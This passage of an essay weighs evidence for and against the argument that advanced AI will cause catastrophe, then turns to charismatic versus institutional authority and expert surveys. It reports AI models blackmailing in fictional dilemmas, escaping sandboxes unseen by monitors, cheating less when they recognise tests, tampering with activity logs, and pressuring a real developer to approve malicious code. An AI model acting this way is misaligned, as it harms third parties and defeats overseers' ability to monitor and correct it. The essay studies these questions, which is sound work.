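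Another defence is that the optimists' theory is equally untested on the powerful systems in dispute. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safer, by releasing versions, watching for problems and fixing them. Their evidence is that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, because their theory concerns systems too powerful for anyone to fix. Both theories predict the improvement equally well, so it can't decide between them.

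A claim that is hard to check may still be true, so failing to answer Andreessen's questions would not by itself bring the probability of an AI catastrophe close to zero.

These defences support being unsure, but Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of their conditional claim. Moving from a 5% probability to 95% requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 361. A chess grandmaster usually wins a few pieces before checkmate, and a theory that justifies this much confidence about what training does to an AI's goals ought likewise to predict something about present systems that rival theories do not.

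Researchers have in fact been testing most of the argument's links, usually without trying to settle this dispute.

### Capability

The first link is that AI will become much more capable than people. It is the easiest to test, and the results mostly support it. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes them as matching or outperforming human experts in a growing number of fields.

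In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an exercise from Anthropic's November assessment of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Participants had 16 hours for a difficult research task. Thirteen of the 16 who worked on viruses that infect bacteria, and 14 of the 16 who worked on rare earths, said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for results that people produced with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic noted that the model was a poor judge of which ideas were new.

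Many versions of the argument also hold that AI will speed up its own development. Mowshowitz reports that METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. None of this contradicts Barnett and colleagues, whose company depends on AI becoming very capable.

### Goals nobody intended

Barnett and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares much more sharply about the second link. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, but nobody could easily have predicted that this would produce a species that likes ice cream. They say that training an AI to be helpful likewise produces motives that nobody can foresee. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns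 during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They think upbringing is a better comparison. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They conclude that "you do get what you train for".

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic that bear directly on this question. A year earlier, the company had found that AI models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model with the goal of serving American interests reads emails and learns that a man called Kyle is having an affair and is about to have the model wiped. Some models used the affair to blackmail him.

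The researchers began with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three kinds of dilemma (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, or about 1% with more training data. Finally, they trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This matched the best result with one twenty-eighth as much text, although the conversations did not include the situation in the test.

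These results partly support both sides. Training on 10,000 examples of exactly the right behaviour did no better than 15%, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the relation between what developers train for and what they get would not be simple. But the relation also turned out to be manageable, and the best method worked in situations unlike the training. The researchers describe many of their results as surprising, which suggests that nobody can yet choose an AI's goals by design, though most of the surprises were favourable.

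Their explanation of the blackmail supports Barnett and colleagues. Nearly all of the older safety training consisted of chats, so when the model had to act by itself, it relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction. It treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. It misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. This looks like imitation of human writing rather than an alien drive, but an AI that imitates fictional villains could still do a great deal of harm if it had real power.

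Other researchers at the company are less encouraged. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation when they trained on the test itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Developers therefore need good tests to distinguish methods that generalise from those that mainly improve the score.

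### Concealment

In the fourth step of the argument, an AI behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer has to. This requires both the ability and the tendency to hide what it is doing.

Companies monitor AI agents partly by having another AI review their actions and the reasoning they write down as they work. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how this oversight was likely to change, and expected it to erode unless somebody intervened. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties it relies on were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. The prediction was made in advance and then checked, as Barnett and colleagues ask. But it isn't unique to people who expect catastrophe, because someone who expects AI to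 stay friendly could also expect a cleverer system to be harder to follow.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the December findings, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives many of the numbers. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this consistently over tens of thousands of words.

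In another experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

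These tests measure ability, since the models were following instructions. They show that concealment is becoming easier but provide little evidence of how often an AI would choose it. The evidence on that question is more limited and less alarming. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, but they had reasoned about it openly. METR found no evidence that any of the agents had successfully falsified its reasoning.

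### When the model suspects a test

Good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the system would behave the same way outside the test. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

Suppose a safe system always passes a safety test, and an unsafe one that suspects nothing passes with probability *m*. Suppose also that the unsafe one recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. The likelihood ratio of a pass, in favour of the system being safe, is then

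$$\frac{1}{r + (1-r)m}$$

If *m* is 20% and the system never recognises a test, the ratio is 5, and a pass raises someone's confidence that the system is safe from 50% to 83%. If the system recognises 90% of tests, the ratio is about 1.09, and a pass raises that confidence only to 52%. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because a system that recognised it once will probably recognise it again.

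The 96% figure is not *r*, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and can reach that conclusion without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure closer to *r*. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its models during automated audits and had a judge decide whether a belief about being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not reporting whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

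A small experiment partly answers this question. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the more restricted release of the same model, a task on which it was tempted to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated 7% of the time. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. If 34% is the model's normal rate on this task, a test that it recognised would understate its cheating by a factor of about five. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The extra line might also have reminded the model to behave, rather than prompting it to deceive the tester.

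Suspicion that a scenario is fictional can also make a system look worse than it is. A model that blackmails Kyle because it treats Kyle as a character in a story might never blackmail a real person. This was a reasonable objection to much of the evidence from fictional dilemmas, but an accident in July 2026 weakened it.

AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions, which affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

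Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, reran the task in simulated copies to find out what had gone wrong. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

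Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, though failing one is still quite informative. This is a problem for optimists, because the improvement they rely on consists largely of passed tests. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested.

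Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems, all from tests in which Claude had been wrongly told that it had no internet connection. Optimists can cite this as evidence that serious incidents are rare. But neither this figure nor the 21% figure (9 of 43 runs) is the rate for ordinary use, because most of the scanned transcripts gave Claude little opportunity to break into outside systems, and the 43 runs came from a test that invited hacking.

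The July incident is also a poor example of "alien drives", because Mythos 5 seems to have been pursuing the goal AISI gave it, with too little concern for whom it hurt. Its behavior is closer to the third step of the argument, in which almost any goal gives an AI reasons to get around obstacles. Barnett and colleagues themselves list reward hacking, in which an AI gets a good score by illegitimate means, among the most plausible future risks.

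### Correction

The argument also depends on developers failing to correct an AI whose goals are wrong. So far, the evidence on this point is mostly against the pessimists. Kutasov and colleagues almost eliminated a serious fault, and in experiments on a smaller model, the gains from training on the constitution survived later rounds of training. In one of their examples, a model that had practised giving ethical advice considers blackmailing Kyle, who intends to wipe it, then lists several alternatives and decides to let him do so.

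In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten known faults in models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's rules. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had not used and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop their own methods, did worse.

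Each of these faults had a public test that measured it, which is what "well-characterized" means in the title. Concealment is again a problem here, because if a system hides a fault, there is no score to improve. Kutasov and colleagues similarly call training directly on a test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. Lindsey's team hopes to avoid this problem by looking inside the network for misaligned reasoning that the model doesn't write down, so that developers needn't rely on its behaviour or statements.

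Someone can accept all the good news about present systems and still worry about future ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, takes this position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" and says he would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average human, but he is very worried about future systems. Kutasov and colleagues likewise say that aligning a superintelligent model is still an unsolved problem, and that they don't yet know whether their methods will keep working as models improve.

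### Takeover and simple models

Testing the last link directly would mean letting an AI try to take over, which nobody should do. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, argue that even indirect experiments tend to require a powerful AI, and so increase the danger if there is one. They therefore ask whether theorists could study the question in a simplified model of the world, as economists and physicists often do.

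Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Kovarik and colleagues define an extreme version, Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, as the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true. Even if it is, people are in danger only if an AI can pursue a goal that far.

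They explain their method with a rocket. Alice is sure that hers will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it is pointing straight at the Moon, which will have moved by the time it arrives. A model that could settle this might be very crude, but the Moon in it has to move. If it stands still, Alice wins the argument only because the model leaves out Bob's reason. Applied to the argument for extinction, the method gives five conditions that any informative model has to meet:

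1. Its designers chose it because it resembles reality at least roughly.
2. The things people care about, such as humans or harm, are made of simpler parts. If the AI simply has one action called "help" and another called "harm", the difficulty of specifying what people want has disappeared.
3. The AI can modify or dismantle almost anything.
4. Some outcomes represent human extinction.
5. The AI has some way around the restrictions on it. It might work through other people or organisations, copy itself, tamper with restraints that are part of the same world, or use something its designers didn't know about.

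To prove anything rigorously, theorists also need to work out the best strategy in the model. They can do that for toy problems and some forms of poker, which don't meet the five conditions, but not for the real world, which meets them all. Each condition makes a model more complicated, so there may be no solvable model that meets all five. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that scientists might then be unable to tell, using current methods, whether the risk of extinction by AI is real.

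This is a good answer to someone who says there is no danger because no formal model shows one. But it doesn't support near-certainty of catastrophe, because if current methods can't detect the danger, they can't establish it either. Kovarik and colleagues add that researchers may be able to split the question into parts and study each in a manageable model, and that a model too complicated to solve can still be useful for experiments.

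Experimenters face a similar trade-off. The July incident was so informative because the test was connected to the internet, which gave Mythos 5 real people to manipulate and options its testers hadn't planned for. The fifth condition includes both as ways around restrictions. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests, which is clearly sensible but makes the tests less like the world the argument is about.

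### Systems that nobody could correct

The remaining step is from systems that developers can correct to systems they can't. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work the first time after it.

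Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp gap. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AI to spend a long period with similar intermediate power, during which people can notice and fix problems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a parable about people who try to enslave dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, once mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody can learn how dragons grow up, because dragons don't exist. That is fair, but a gradual rise in power doesn't guarantee a gradual rise in misbehaviour, since an AI that was waiting for its chance would behave well throughout the intermediate period.

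In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI in it could go rogue and succeed. His plan begins with getting AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and the hard part is making sure that it still behaves well on dangerous ones. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on one kind of situation improved behaviour in a very different kind, which is mildly encouraging, but every situation they used was safe in Carlsmith's sense. Testers could try to persuade an AI that it could go rogue and succeed when it couldn't, but this will get harder if models keep getting better at recognising tests.

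Barnett and colleagues' view should lose support, by the standards they set out, if an AI developed a persistent aim that nobody had trained into it and that didn't come from human writing, if fixes stopped working as systems grew, or if one generation was easy to control and the next was far too powerful to stop. Further friendly conversation with AIs should count for very little by Yudkowsky and Soares's standards. They ought to be more impressed if researchers could read an AI's goals from its internal workings and use them to predict correctly how it would behave in new situations.

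Both could also predict the same measurement, such as how often each new generation misbehaves when neither its words nor its internal workings show any sign that it suspects a test. Suppose an optimist gives a 90% chance that the next generation will do better than the last on this measure, and a pessimist gives 50%. An improvement would multiply the odds that the optimist is right by 1.8, and a failure to improve would divide them by 5. A run of such results would be good evidence about whether correction is keeping up with capability. It would be weaker evidence about the first dangerous input, because the developers could still have switched the system off in all of those tests.

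## Charismatic and institutional authority

Very few people can test an AI system for hidden goals or check a physicist's calculations about black holes. Everyone else has to decide whom to believe, and the usual advice is to trust institutions and distrust gurus. The proposed distinction is that people accept a prophecy because of who announces it, and a risk assessment because of the offices, rules and reviews behind it.

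### Prophets and priests

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) distinguished three kinds of authority that people accept as legitimate. Legal authority rests on rules, and people obey whoever holds the office, such as a tax inspector. Traditional authority rests on custom, as with a hereditary king. Charismatic authority rests on followers' belief that a particular person has exceptional gifts. Weber meant these as pure types, which real leaders usually combine. According to the University of Oregon's *Soc 461/561* lecture notes, he also thought that charisma exists only once a group recognises it, so someone who hears God's voice but persuades nobody has no charismatic authority.

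The notes quote Weber's definition of a prophet as "a purely individual bearer of charisma" who proclaims religious teaching because of a personal mission. A priest has authority because he serves a sacred tradition and holds an office in it. Weber thought it was no accident that almost no prophets had been priests, in a passage that First Things' *Prophet and priest* quotes. (He overstated this. The Bible introduces both Jeremiah and Ezekiel as members of priestly families.)

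Kenyon College's *The Priest and the Prophet (Max Weber)* summarises Weber's view that prophets can start a religion but cannot sustain it. When the founder dies, the followers need a successor, an income and some way of settling disputes, so charisma has to become routine. They may search for a successor who shows the right signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do for a new Dalai Lama. Or they may attach charisma to an office, as the Catholic Church does when it ordains a priest, so that the person in the office need not be remarkable.

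Weber was comparing two religious figures, so his distinction cannot separate religion from science. A church and a geological survey both have offices and procedures that outlast their members. Whether those procedures can reveal mistakes matters more for judging a warning.

Suppose half of all draft warnings contain a serious error, and a review panel approves 90% of the sound drafts and 30% of the flawed ones. A sound draft is then three times as likely to be approved as a flawed one, so approval raises the chance that a warning is sound from 50% to 75%. Approval from followers who accept whatever their leader announces doesn't change that chance, however many of them there are. People who disagree with a leader also tend to leave, so agreement among those who stay is weaker evidence that the leader is right.

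### The Watch Tower Society and 1975

Jehovah's Witnesses began in the 1870s as an informal Bible study group, according to *Jehovah's Witnesses*, a scholarly overview. By the 1960s they had a worldwide organisation, the Watch Tower Bible and Tract Society, with a headquarters, ranks of officials and a publishing house that left authors' names off its books. The Society is a good example of charismatic authority that had become routine.

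The Watch Tower Society dated the creation of Adam to 4026 BC, so 6,000 years of human history would end in 1975. In 1966 it published a book suggesting that it would be appropriate for Christ's thousand-year reign to coincide with the seventh millennium of human existence. JWfacts' *1975*, a page by critics of the Witnesses, collects this and later statements. The sociologist Richard Singelenberg studied the effect on Dutch Witnesses in *It Separated the Wheat from the Chaff* (1989). He stresses that the Society never said flatly that the world would end in 1975, in a passage quoted in Watchtower Documents' *Watchtower Reworks the 6000-year Formula*. The Society wrote first of a probable apocalypse and later of a possible one, but the effect on the Witnesses' preaching was still "startling". In May 1974 its monthly bulletin praised members who were selling their homes to spend the remaining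 time as full-time preachers. In 1980 the Society admitted that its publications had aroused "considerable expectation".

By this marker, the 1975 warning should count as a risk assessment. An organisation, rather than a prophet, issued it through its usual channels, and the wording was more cautious than Harold Camping's or Paul Ehrlich's. But the Society's procedures kept its teaching uniform, and members who tried to correct it risked expulsion. In 1977 Carl Olof Jonsson, a Swedish Witness, sent headquarters a long treatise arguing that another of the Society's dates, 607 BC for the fall of Jerusalem, was about 20 years too early. Historians agree with him, but the Witnesses expelled him in 1982.

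### Clair Patterson and lead

Institutions with scientific staff can also protect a mistake. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, warned that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead in their bodies as was natural. The leading authority on lead was Robert Kehoe, the medical director of a company that made lead additives for petrol. He had taught for decades that the usual levels were natural and harmless, and public health officials largely accepted this. When the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, set up a panel on lead in the air a few years later, it left Patterson out.

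Patterson was right. He had noticed the problem while measuring the age of the Earth, because lead from the air kept contaminating his samples. He had built an unusually clean laboratory to keep it out. He and his colleagues then found that the lead in Greenland's snow had risen steeply since the industrial revolution. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

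Patterson was nearly alone, but he did not depend on charisma. Anyone with a clean enough laboratory could repeat his measurements, so nobody had to believe that he had a special gift. Weber's types of authority describe why people obey, but do not cover people who check a claim for themselves.

### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded in 1945 by Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists, combines institutional authority with prophetic imagery. Since 1947 it has published the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight represents catastrophe. On 27 January 2026 its Science and Security Board, which consults a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, moved the clock four seconds forward. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) gives the new setting, the closest to midnight ever.

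The seconds on the Doomsday Clock are not a unit of measurement. In 1991, after the Cold War, the Clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight, twelve times as far away as 85 seconds, but the board that sets it does not claim that the danger is now twelve times as great. The board gives no probability or date, so nobody can calculate the setting independently or check its accuracy afterwards. The setting is also not a prediction of doom, since the board moves the hands back when governments reduce the dangers, according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026).

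The Doomsday Clock is best read as a panel's opinion presented as a picture. The opinion may be well informed, and the board publishes its reasons. But people who cite "85 seconds" as a scientific finding are using the scientists' standing to support a number that no scientific method produced. Nor is the number an estimate of the danger from AI, because the board considered AI and disinformation together with expiring nuclear treaties and climate change. *Disruptive technologies* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) begins its discussion of AI with the technology's rapid growth and its tendency to produce false information.

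### Yudkowsky and the rationalists

The case for calling the AI catastrophe argument charismatic starts with Yudkowsky. He did not attend high school or university, so his authority never came from an academic post. He gained his following by writing, above all the Sequences, a long series of blog posts on how to think more rationally. Ozy Brennan's 2025 *Asterisk* article *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* describes how the Sequences drew together the rationalist community, many of whose members came to share his fears about AI.

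Brennan, a member of the community, reports that it has hosted "perhaps half a dozen" small groups with very strange beliefs. Members of two of these groups, unconnected with each other, ended up interacting with what they took to be demons. This is embarrassing for a movement devoted to clear thinking. A plausible explanation, which fits Weber's account of charismatic authority, is that people who believe that everything is at stake and that ordinary thinking is not good enough may be more willing to submit to someone who promises a better way to think.

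A critic who uses these groups as evidence against the argument about AI would need to show that they are more common around false beliefs than around true ones, which is doubtful. If astronomers found an asteroid that was certain to hit the Earth, some people would surely form cults around it. The groups are better evidence of how believing in an approaching catastrophe can affect people, which is a good reason for the community to worry about them.

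Yudkowsky also differs from Weber's prophet in that he claims no revelation and warns his readers against devotion. *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, one of the Sequences, argues that groups drift towards it unless their members resist. A leader can preach independence and still be obeyed, so his readers' behaviour is better evidence than what he tells them. Many of them disagree with him openly, and one wrote the reply to his "death with dignity" post. Christiano and Hubinger take the danger very seriously, but neither shares his near-certainty.

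Some of the best-known people who now warn of extinction from AI never depended on Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had been famous for decades as pioneers of the kind of AI now in use when they began to speak about extinction in 2023. Yudkowsky helped make the idea respectable enough to discuss, but they could have reached the same view from their own field without his work.

### What the institutions assert

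Hinton and Bengio both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in May 2023, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In its single 22-word sentence, the signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't specify how large the risk is, when it might arrive or how it would come about, so people who put the risk at 1% and at 90% could both sign. Open letters also don't go through review, so the statement shows what eminent people were willing to endorse, not that anyone had checked their reasons.

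The International AI Safety Report is closer to the climate panel's reports. Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries nominate advisers. The second edition, published in February 2026, discusses "loss of control", meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It concludes that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities this would require but were improving in relevant ways. It also notes that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and it gives no probability of extinction.

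In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Qiushi* has enormous institutional authority, but that authority is political. The essay is good evidence of what the Party is prepared to say and weaker evidence about AI, because the journal's editors answer to the Party and are not a scientific review panel.

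These three bodies all treat extinction as a possibility that governments should take seriously, but none of them predicts it. Their claim is much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares's.

### Asking the researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of how likely AI researchers think an AI catastrophe is. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences responded. All of them were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes. The median answer for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

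Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2%, which is so much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The researchers' answers varied too widely for either figure to represent a shared view.

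The answers also depended on the wording. Another group, asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so its probability cannot be higher than that of all the ways combined. In the combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance of being able to do every *job* until 2116. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

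Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take the survey, which AI Impacts had invited about 20,000 people to complete. He objected that many of the questions took the "AI-doomer" point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others refused for the same reason, the survey's figures are too high. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four different questions about outcomes like extinction got similar answers. That addresses concerns about the wording of any one question, but not Dietterich's objection to the outlook behind the questions.

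*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. It asked them to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, rather than to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Only about 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at about 11%, and 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

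The 3% doesn't contradict the 5%, because the two figures measure different things. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The 3% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers into about 50 categories. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0%, and "disempowerment" had 1.0%. Together with existential risk, they come to as much as 8.4%, nearly the same as misinformation at 8.8%. The survey does show that most researchers in 2024 weren't preoccupied with existential risk.

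AI researchers may be more worried now than they were in 2023. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The comparison is only suggestive, because the surveys had different questions and respondents, and support for slowing down doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is.

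Researchers are much less alarmed than people who come to hear about the danger. An audience surveyed before a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question the researchers answered. Average opinion at such an event, or inside any movement, mostly reflects who chose to take part.

### One outlook, several letterheads

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked in the field, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that research on existential risk was too uniform to be trusted as it stood. They said that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated it, combining transhumanism with the views that the best outcome has the most total happiness and that the far future matters enormously. Cremer and Kemp thought these values, which few people outside the field hold, affected which dangers researchers studied and which remedies they proposed. They wanted a more diverse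 field and more democratic decisions. Cremer wrote that some colleagues had tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely because they feared offending funders.

In the earlier example of a review panel, approval by a second, fully independent panel would raise the chance that a warning was sound from 75% to 90%, but approval by a panel that shared all the first one's assumptions would leave it at 75%. Cremer and Kemp's criticism applies most to specialised institutes that share funders and friends. It applies less to thousands of conference authors, most of whom don't work on the subject, and hardly at all to *Qiushi*.

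AI researchers share some interests that could lead them to understate the dangers of AI. People rarely like to think that their life's work is dangerous, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much.

### Who gains from a warning

Critics often suspect that AI companies encourage the warnings because they make the product seem powerful enough to be worth a lot of money. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Amanda Shendruk (2026) objects that an Anthropic researcher's figure of 10% makes a claim with no data behind it seem scientific. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection.

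The theory that AI companies' warnings are marketing fits poorly with what the companies have been asking for. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes companies that want somebody to slow them all down. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in a personal essay that a loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act". Companies risk little by making such requests if nobody will grant them, and the Trump administration says America cannot pause because "the Chinese won't pause". But OpenAI also paused parts of its own development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A pause delays a company's own work, so it is better evidence of real concern than an essay.

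Individual employees who warn about AI can lose more than they gain. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). He warned that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence (Chivers, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, responded with a personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade, which McGreevy reported the next day (*Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, 2026). Christiano then spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*,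 2026).

People who give up a good job to issue a warning probably mean it, and their sacrifice is strong evidence against the idea that the warning is a sales pitch. But sincere people are often wrong, and the Jehovah's Witnesses who sold their homes were sincere too. Coxon's and Hubinger's views deserve extra weight mainly because they have seen how the AI companies work from the inside. That experience is more relevant to whether the companies are careful than to what a superintelligence would do.

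### The claim and the claimant

Authority matters less the more readers can check a claim for themselves. Someone who repeated Patterson's measurements could ignore both his reputation and Kehoe's, just as someone who looked into the evidence for Adam's creation in 4026 BC could ignore how well the Society was organised. Much of the AI catastrophe argument still depends on judgement, and for those parts it is reasonable to give some weight to who believes them and how they came to that belief.

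But the two kinds of authority support different claims. Eminent scientists, a large share of surveyed researchers and official bodies in rival countries support the view that AI might cause human extinction and that governments should work to prevent it. A critic who traces this view to one charismatic blogger describes part of its history but doesn't address most of its present support. The view that superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone has no such backing. The surveyed researchers' median estimate of 5% counts against it, but only mildly, because their answers changed so much with the wording. Readers who accept near-certainty because Yudkowsky is brilliant or saw the danger early are relying on charisma in Weber's sense, which is a weaker reason than being persuaded by the argument itself.

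## Readiness to update

The Watch Tower Society had expected the end in 1914 and the return of the biblical patriarchs in 1925 before it turned to 1975. It kept its faith in Bible chronology each time it changed the date. Scientists also change their forecasts, so whether a changed forecast suggests prophecy or science depends on how the change came about.

Forecasters fully update if they say beforehand what evidence would change their forecast, if that evidence could change it in either direction, and if they revise it in proportion to the strength of the evidence, as Bayes' rule requires. If they change the date but keep the same reasons and confidence, they are rescheduling.

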